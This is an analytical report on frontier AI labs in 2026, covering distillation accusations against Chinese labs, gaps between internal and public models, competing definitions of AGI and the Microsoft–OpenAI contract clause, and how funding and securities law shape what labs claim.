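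On X, Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the US claims of IP theft, joking that Fable had gone public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the joke along with experts' complaints about the lack of evidence. The real interval was longer, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Fable 5 on June 10, five weeks before Kimi K3's launch. Five weeks is still very little time to train a model of that size from scratch, but distillation can come late in training, after most of the work is done.

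OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity the company saw to the first week of July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Unless the campaign began earlier without OpenAI noticing, it could have contributed little to that model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

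Nobody has measured how much capability distillation transfers to the Chinese models, which would require training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs. Moonshot could run that experiment, but outsiders can't, because at launch it did not disclose Kimi K3's training data or methods (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*). Anthropic says its experiments found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected, but it doesn't say how large the uplift was. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it uses distillation to argue for export controls on chips.

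The number of exchanges isn't enough to determine how much distillation helped a lab either. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would come to 0.3 trillion tokens, about 2% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal in post-training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

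Some people look for signs of distillation in test scores. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking and mathematics could be one. One version of this idea is that Claude refuses many hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking. That can't explain the weak mathematics, since Claude doesn't refuse to do mathematics. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is another difficulty for the idea. Anthropic has warned that it rivals Claude Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, but Anthropic also says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos. If both statements are right, Z.ai reached that level without distilling Mythos.

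scaling01 took a different approach and looked for the moment when Chinese progress sped up. Since about August to October 2025, the leading Chinese labs have gained faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American ones, despite having less computing power. Distillation might explain that, but so might the greater ease of following a path that someone else has found, or a focus on the skills the index rewards. scaling01 concludes only that distillation's contribution is greater than zero. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly part of Kimi K3's success and nowhere near all of it, which is about as far as the evidence goes.

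American companies also build on Chinese models. Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model, and Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 itself, as MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports. A distilled model's abilities are real, so distillation doesn't falsify a score as contamination does. But it may exaggerate the developer's ability to keep up without a stronger model to learn from, and a lab that relied on it heavily would struggle to take the lead.

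### Models kept inside the lab

When a lab doesn't release a model publicly, most evaluators can't score it and rivals can't easily distil it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7, and the general public couldn't use it even then. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about equally capable, came out on June 9. Anthropic therefore reached that level in February, April or June, depending on whether you count from staff access, announcement or public release. scaling01 uses April because the model that staff had in February may have been an earlier version.

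The gap between internal and public models seems to have persisted. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. "Far more powerful" doesn't translate into a gap in months, and people inside a lab may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what it has.

Published results give outsiders something to check, such as the mathematical proofs that labs released in autumn 2026 from internal models. Mathematicians can verify a proof without trusting the lab, and its date shows that the lab had a model capable of producing it by then. But a proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much computing power the model used, or whether it would beat a public model at ordinary office work.

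Holding models back affects the measured lag in a simple way. If a lab's "hold" is the time between finishing a model and releasing it,

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's hold − follower's hold

Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model that matches one an American lab released five months earlier. If the American lab held its model for two months before release and the Chinese lab released its own at once, the true lag is seven months. If both labs held their models for two months, the lag is five months. If the American lab held its model for two months and the Chinese lab for three, the lag is four months. Likewise, scaling01's estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3 would become 6.4 to 7.3 if American labs alone had held their models for two months.

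Adding only the American delay, as people often do, is therefore a mistake. scaling01 suggests that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add about a month, which is a reason to think they hold back finished models longer than Chinese labs do. But how long Chinese labs hold theirs is mostly unknown. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 is unfinished or ready but unreleased.

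A lab can also look nearer to the frontier because the leading labs have started waiting longer to release their models. If American labs hold models back for four months instead of two, each level of ability reaches the public two months later, and the measured Chinese lag shrinks by two months even though no Chinese model has improved. scaling01 thinks this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up, because legal uncertainty was making OpenAI and Anthropic hold back their strongest models that summer.

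### Chips, money, people and methods

A lab's resources offer clues about what it will release next, but they can mislead. xAI trained Grok 4 with far more compute than went into most of its rivals' models, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, yet in September 2026 its best model still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A company's chips can also serve a competitor's models. SpaceX owns xAI, but some of its capacity goes to Anthropic through a compute partnership.

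Chinese labs' computing capacity is harder to measure. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand, and Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. A count of the Nvidia chips inside China would miss both.

High spending doesn't guarantee a strong model. Meta spent heavily on its research team and computing, yet its model Muse Wonder scored far below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. The spending may take longer to produce results, since scaling01 says that Meta, like OpenAI and SpaceX, is working on a model of about 10 trillion parameters.

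Many people made the opposite mistake about DeepSeek. The widely repeated $6 million cost figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from multiplying its 2.8 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour. As Mowshowitz points out, people compared it with American labs' entire budgets, although it left out DeepSeek's staff, its earlier experiments and the cost of buying chips.

DeepSeek looks stronger when judged by its methods. In 2024 it published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long inputs, and Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 the next year. Moonshot has since published two design changes, which it says, along with other improvements, made Kimi K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Adoption by competitors is better evidence of a lab's research ability than its press releases, because competitors risk their own computing budgets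 on the methods they adopt.

But that kind of evidence can go out of date. Mistral's Mixtral, released in December 2023, helped popularise open-weight models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a design that DeepSeek and Moonshot also use. Mistral still trains its own models, but its low scores in 2026 put it well behind the labs that now use that design.

The share of a lab's research that AI does may become the most important indicator, because a lab whose models speed up its own work could get further ahead of the others. But a high share can overstate the speedup. If coding takes up 40% of researchers' time and AI does nine-tenths of it instantly, the whole job still takes 64% as long as before, so research goes only about 1.6 times as fast. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is more useful than a count of AI-written code, though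 Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it. The AI doing the research may also belong to another lab. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and to study new model designs.

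## What do labs mean by AGI, and who could declare it reached?

Any definition of AGI compares AI with people, so it has to specify which people the AI must match and at which tasks. The labs' definitions differ, and several labs have never given one that anyone could test.

### The labs' own definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the systems must outperform people, not just match them, and must need little supervision. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) summarised the definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. The word "cognitive" isn't in the charter, and adding it makes the target much easier to reach because it excludes nursing,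 building and driving.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that nobody can be sure a system outperforms people at paid work until employers use it. Employers may hold back for legal or ethical reasons even if the system is good enough.

OpenAI has used other definitions too. When it announced its partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person, combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet one of OpenAI's descriptions but not another. It might do most office work competently without any of Curie's originality, or make discoveries in physics but be too unreliable to run a payroll.

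In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale to replace a single threshold. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of it. The scale runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, which outperforms all humans. Level 1 ("emerging") is about as good as an unskilled adult, Level 2 ("competent") matches the median skilled adult, and Levels 3 and 4 reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. Narrow and general systems are rated separately, so AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at Level 4 as a narrow system but has no general rating. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also by Google DeepMind researchers, lists the mental abilities that an AGI should match and argues that the lack of ways to measure progress toward AGI makes it hard to write good policy.

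Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that last days or weeks. This definition requires more intelligence than the charter's, but it doesn't require the system to have a body or to outperform people at most kinds of work.

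Meta and Microsoft talk about superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence" describes how it would help its owner, for example with goals and friendships, but gives no test for when it has arrived. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote that year about a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people, stays within limits and may specialise in one field. An exceptionally good medical system could qualify, though it would lack both the generality and the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires.

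The leading Chinese labs also aim for AGI but define it no more precisely. DeepSeek says it is dedicated to achieving AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that mathematics and code are a natural testing ground for AGI because, like Go, they are closed systems in which results can be checked. Z.ai's technical report on GLM-4.5 comes closest to a definition, associating AGI with "human-level cognitive abilities across a wide range of domains". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would free people from 80% of their daily work and was only a starting point for superintelligence. Moonshot's slogan, about finding the best way to convert energy into intelligence, includes no endpoint.

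Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, rejects the idea of AGI. He told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI is about "creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. He objects to the rhetoric more than to any particular definition. A company can doubt that AGI is a useful goal and still build models that would meet Google DeepMind's lower levels of AGI.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, shows how much depends on the choice of definition. It easily outperforms an unskilled adult at a wide range of computer tasks, so it is at least an "emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale, as were the chatbots of 2023. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) looked for evidence that the model meets this standard, found none in public, and settled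 on "proto-AGI". If physical work counts, the model has little chance of meeting it, because it can't lift a patient or repair a roof. People who agree on what GPT-6 Astra can do could therefore disagree about whether AGI arrived in 2023 or hasn't arrived yet.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed attempt by outsiders to settle what the term means. It defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and breaks this into ten abilities. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of results on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

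| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as judging whether "tref" rhymes with "gref", repeating a rhythm or retelling a story heard earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks instead of fixing one set of questions, so a lab can't prepare by memorising the answers. But people grade the results by hand, so two graders may give the same model different scores.

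GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is the most contentious in the table. The model doesn't learn continually from its conversations, so it needs the background again each time. Developers get around this by giving it very long inputs or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as substitutes, because they hide the missing ability and fail on work that builds up over weeks. An employer might reasonably disagree, since an assistant with no memory but excellent notes can still do a lot of paid work. A model could therefore satisfy OpenAI's charter while scoring zero for storing memories.

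Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. GPT-5 averages 97% of the available marks on knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and 40% on the other seven abilities. Its total score would rise from 57% to 68% if those first three counted for half the total instead of 30%, and fall to 46% if they counted for a tenth.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking an ordinary average at all, since it lets good mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

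average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score on one ability, out of 100. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more, and as p nears zero the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The objection is good, but the new score is too sensitive to values near zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 100 instead of 0 for storing memories, its abilities would hardly differ, but its overall score would rise from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on the abstract reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because the two percentages measure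 different things. The table of ten scores is more informative than any total, and Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing it alongside the total.

The scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues stop at GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used these scores in November 2026. Newer models would presumably score higher, but not because of their most famous results. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so proving a famous conjecture would add nothing. A model that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it would still have a form of amnesia that severely limited it.

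### When a declaration had legal force

For almost seven years, the word AGI affected who owned what. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, and those rights were to change once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies revised the arrangement several times:

| Agreement | Who decided | Test for AGI | Effect of a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft loses access to later models |
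| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | Ability to generate about $100 billion in total profit | Microsoft loses access to later models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not published | Microsoft loses its share of revenue, its exclusive rights and access to research methods, but keeps models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | None on payments |

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a licence to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract stayed private until the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman in 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI almost exactly as the charter does. OpenAI's board could by itself declare that AGI had been reached. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* explains that Microsoft's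 executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

On paper, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, while Microsoft benefited from delay. This mattered little in 2019 because OpenAI had hardly anything to sell. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, OpenAI could threaten to take back technology that Microsoft had used to build products such as Copilot. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

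The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reported in 2023 made it harder to declare that AGI had been reached. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes an account that emerged in December 2024, according to which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* called this definition patently ludicrous and decidedly in Microsoft's favour, because OpenAI had never made a profit and expected about $4 billion in revenue that year.

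The profit test is a poor definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early backers everything it owed them. Reuters compares the problem to catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters. Vague terms in those bonds led to long legal fights, so the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Profit is easier to observe than "economically valuable work", although the phrase "ability to generate" left OpenAI some room to declare AGI before it had earned the money.

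Microsoft could also have retaliated if OpenAI had declared AGI in the summer of 2025 to push it out. Court documents examined by GeekWire show that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it a veto over changes to OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI needed to restructure by the end of 2025 or lose a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring.

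### The expert panel and the end of the clause

The two companies reached an agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft got rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel verified AGI.

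This reduced what Microsoft could lose, but large sums still depended on the date. Reuters puts the revenue share at about 20%, and OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so at that level Microsoft would receive over $4 billion for each year without an AGI declaration. Because Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, each dollar OpenAI no longer had to pay would add roughly 27 cents to the value of Microsoft's stake, leaving Microsoft about 73 cents worse off. A declaration would also help Microsoft slightly, by ending a limit on how much compute it could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology.

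OpenAI still had good reason to want an early declaration, but now it had to persuade the panel. Outsiders couldn't judge how hard that would be because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, the companies hadn't published the panel's criteria or said who would sit on it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI.

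In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Microsoft's income from the revenue share therefore still depended on the panel.

The Amazon deal may also have contained an AGI clause. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $35 billion of the money only if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon would have to pay if OpenAI listed or if a second event occurred. Amazon had redacted the definition of that event. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign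 that the redacted event wasn't AGI. But his remark doesn't settle the matter, because the reported AGI milestone would trigger a payment rather than end the deal.

If the hidden event was AGI, declaring it early would have brought OpenAI $35 billion from Amazon and ended its payments to Microsoft. Amazon had completed the investment by the end of July without giving a reason, although OpenAI hadn't gone public (PYMNTS, *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*). Under the filings, Amazon could also buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, so the completed investment isn't evidence of a secret AGI declaration.

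By then Microsoft's clause was gone. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, as did *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). The announcement also doesn't mention the research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether that part of the October agreement still applies.

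Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, and in return OpenAI can no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring that it has reached AGI. OpenAI gained a cap on those payments and the freedom to sell through any cloud provider. Neither company now has much to gain under the contract from calling AGI early or late, though such a claim may still help OpenAI with investors.

### Who benefits from a vague term

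OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a little over four months later. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also wrote the 2019 announcement that compared AGI to Curie, Turing and Bach.

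OpenAI doesn't seem to have waited until claiming AGI had no financial consequences, because the clause hadn't kept its leaders quiet before. Reuters reports that Altman said "we built AGI" on a podcast in late 2025, when billions of dollars still depended on a formal declaration, and nothing happened. The contract gave OpenAI much more reason to be careful about formal declarations than about what its leaders said in interviews.

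A vague term like AGI protects labs because no result can prove their claims wrong. If critics object, as Australian specialists did in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the lab can answer that it meant something looser. Investors, job applicants and ministers can each interpret the term in the way that matters most to them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes a technical term whose meaning has drifted as it spread beyond scientific papers.

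There is also an innocent explanation. AI is far better at some things than others, so any single line between AGI and everything before it is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI made this argument in March 2025, writing that it had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The argument is reasonable, but it was awkward for OpenAI because its contract at the time depended on a single declaration that AGI had been reached.

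Several leaders have since backed away from the term. In his essay, Amodei called it imprecise and burdened by its associations with science fiction. Altman said in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term", and a year later, days before Brockman welcomed the AGI era, he dismissed it as "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. The principles Altman published for OpenAI in April 2026 mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the charter, according to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). They also omit the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that got close to AGI first. That promise was hard to enforce, but it was one of the few commitments that gave OpenAI a reason to care whether someone else had met the definition of AGI.

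Terms that replace AGI aren't necessarily better defined. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said they would rather aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Such a researcher sounds easier to test for, but they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes.

In February 2025 Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real measure would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. The standard is clear and extremely demanding, and no lab could meet it just by announcing AGI. It also suited Microsoft, which at that time would keep its rights for as long as OpenAI didn't declare AGI.

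## How does money shape what labs say about AGI?

A lab that spends more than it earns has to persuade investors to cover the difference. They will do so only if they think a very large payoff is possible, and AGI is the largest payoff anyone is offering. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on a declaration of AGI, so its main financial reason to talk about AGI is now to raise the price investors will pay for its shares.

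### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. It is least informative when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A lab's chief executive is in that position when telling investors that AGI is close, because an executive who privately expected AGI in 2050 would want to tell them the same thing.

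A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what it implies. Suppose a founder can spend $1 billion of personal money on a data centre that pays back $10 billion if AGI arrives within five years, and nothing otherwise. A founder who thinks the chance is 20% expects $2 billion back and builds it, while one who thinks it is 2% expects only $200 million and doesn't. Outsiders who see the data centre go up therefore learn something about what the founder believes.

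Outsiders learn much less about a founder's beliefs from a lab's spending when other people are paying. Suppose a project costs $1 billion, and a doubtful founder puts its expected payoff at only $200 million. If investors put up $950 million and take half the payoff, the founder risks $50 million for an expected $100 million, and so builds it, just as a confident founder would. Most of the money the labs have spent came from investors, so their enormous spending is weaker evidence of their leaders' beliefs than it looks.

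Insiders' sales of their own shares are a slightly better guide, though still weak evidence about AGI. When Anthropic (2026) announced the terms of its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, existing holders were selling fewer than 24 million of the 825 million shares on offer, or about 3%. OpenAI's staff have cashed out more. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元* (2026), they sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and the company bought back another $7 billion worth in 2026. But banks usually limit what insiders can sell in an IPO, and an employee whose savings are all in one company has good reason to sell some shares even if AGI is a year away.

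### What a percentage point of belief is worth

Imagine a lab that will be worth $10 trillion if it succeeds in building AGI and $300 billion if it fails. These numbers are invented. If investors put the chance of success at p, the lab is worth, in trillions of dollars,

10p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 9.7p

Each added percentage point of belief therefore adds $97 billion to the lab's value, which is $1.27 trillion at 10% and about $1.76 trillion at 15%. Hardly anyone can tell a 10% chance from an 11% chance, yet the difference is worth almost twice OpenAI's current yearly revenue.

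Making success sound more valuable works about as well. If investors still put the chance of success at 10% but come to think it would be worth $11 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the expected value rises by $100 billion. The expected arrival date matters even more. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay about $5 trillion today for a certain $10 trillion in five years, but only about $2.5 trillion if it were ten years away. A lab that needs capital therefore benefits when investors think AGI is likely, will be hugely valuable and will arrive soon.

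The lab gets this benefit only when it sells shares or pays people with them. To raise $80 billion, the imaginary lab must sell a 6.3% stake if investors believe the 10% figure, but only 4.6% if they believe the 15% figure.

### The figures at the end of 2026

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. The shares closed at just over $97 on November 19, their first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, though estimates that exclude those shares are lower.

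| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.75 trillion (November) | $852 billion (August); in talks at $1.2 trillion or more (September) |
| Revenue | $16.8 billion in the third quarter | About $50 billion a year at November's pace |
| Computing commitments | About $800 billion | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (Altman, November 2025) |

Anthropic is no longer burning cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds from the company's prospectus that it has raised $141 billion in its history and still has $131 billion. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, and a reported loss of about $80 billion came from an accounting rule that requires a company to record a loss on certain notes when its share price rises. But its computing commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so it still needs either very fast growth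 or more outside funding.

OpenAI depends more on investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this revenue pace had not changed in two months and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Others had reported a pace of $70 billion. Based on the year-old total in the table, OpenAI's commitments equal 28 years of revenue at the current pace. Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) reports that in June the company was considering delaying its own listing until 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. By September, The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reported, it was in early talks with private investors at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. Brockman welcomed "the AGI era" that same month, when the claim could help attract investors, though the timing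 proves nothing about his motives.

Investors' appetite for risk can also move these valuations, so they don't directly measure what investors think about AGI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that some had floated $2 trillion for the company a few weeks before it set a price range that topped out at $1.4 trillion. AI shares had been falling generally. In the invented example, the difference between $2 trillion and $1.4 trillion would mean that investors had cut their estimate from about 18% to 11%, even though only their appetite for risk may have changed.

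### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of the money circulates between Anthropic and its investors. Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, reports that they were set to own nearly 15% and 14% of it, respectively, after the IPO. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Companies from across the AI chip supply chain bought shares in a separate $26 billion private sale, according to Parekh.

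A supplier's investment in a lab is weak evidence for the lab's claims. Suppose a chip maker buys a $10 billion stake in a lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect paid $4 billion for its stake, so it can profit even if it thinks the lab is overpriced, but other investors see the full $10 billion as a sign of confidence in the lab.

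Circular financing also makes financial trouble spread more easily. If a lab ran short of money, its suppliers would lose a customer and part of their investment at the same time, even if every lab's forecast were honest.

Some of these ties are not circular. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the three companies' cloud services, but the final buyers were mostly other businesses that wanted to use Claude.

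### Labs with other sources of money

Labs that don't need outside money also talk about AGI, so fundraising can't be the only reason for such talk. Google DeepMind's parent company makes large profits from advertising, and DeepMind's founders were aiming at AGI long before there was a product to sell. Meta is also very profitable, and Zuckerberg controls most of its votes, so he can spend on "personal superintelligence" without asking other shareholders. Both companies still have some financial reason to promote AGI. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and its stake in Anthropic gains value if investors believe Anthropic. Research divisions inside large companies also have to compete for their budgets, and outsiders rarely see what they promise in the process.

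DeepSeek is the most useful comparison because its founder's hedge fund paid for its early work. In a 2024 interview with 36Kr, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had no plans to raise money in the short term. He was still aiming for AGI, and when asked for a date he gave a range of two, five or ten years. DeepSeek has since taken outside money, so a more precise forecast from Liang now might suggest that funding affects what labs say about AGI.

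Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Both companies say they are working towards AGI, and both sold shares without having to give a date for reaching it. Their losses had been several times their revenue. Hong Kong law, like American law, makes companies and their directors liable for false statements in a prospectus, so investors could weigh the distant aim against audited losses.

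These companies are few and differ in much besides their funding, but comparing them suggests that money affects how confident and specific a lab's claims about AGI are more than whether the lab wants to build it. A lab that wants AGI for other reasons will also seek investors who believe in it.

### What the law punishes

Under securities law, false statements can cost a company money. In the United States, the strictest rule covers the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, if that document contains an important false statement, the company is liable to buyers even if it made the mistake in good faith. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. Anthropic sold roughly 980 million shares at $83. If a false statement came to light and caused the price to fall to $43,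 buyers could claim up to $40 a share, or about $39 billion.

The rules are looser for private companies such as OpenAI. They can't lawfully deceive investors either, but an investor who sues for fraud generally has to show that the company did so knowingly or recklessly, which is hard to show for a forecast. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it. Courts also dismiss lawsuits over statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "We are in the AGI era" is probably that vague, so companies have a legal reason to prefer terms without a precise meaning.

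In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that largely protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as one and attaches meaningful warnings. It does not cover initial public offerings or companies that have not yet begun reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic therefore wrote its prospectus without it, although courts give some similar protection to forecasts that come with specific warnings. Anthropic can now use the safe harbour for most of its forecasts. If its leaders make bolder predictions to investors in 2027 than they did in the prospectus, this added legal protection could be part of the reason.

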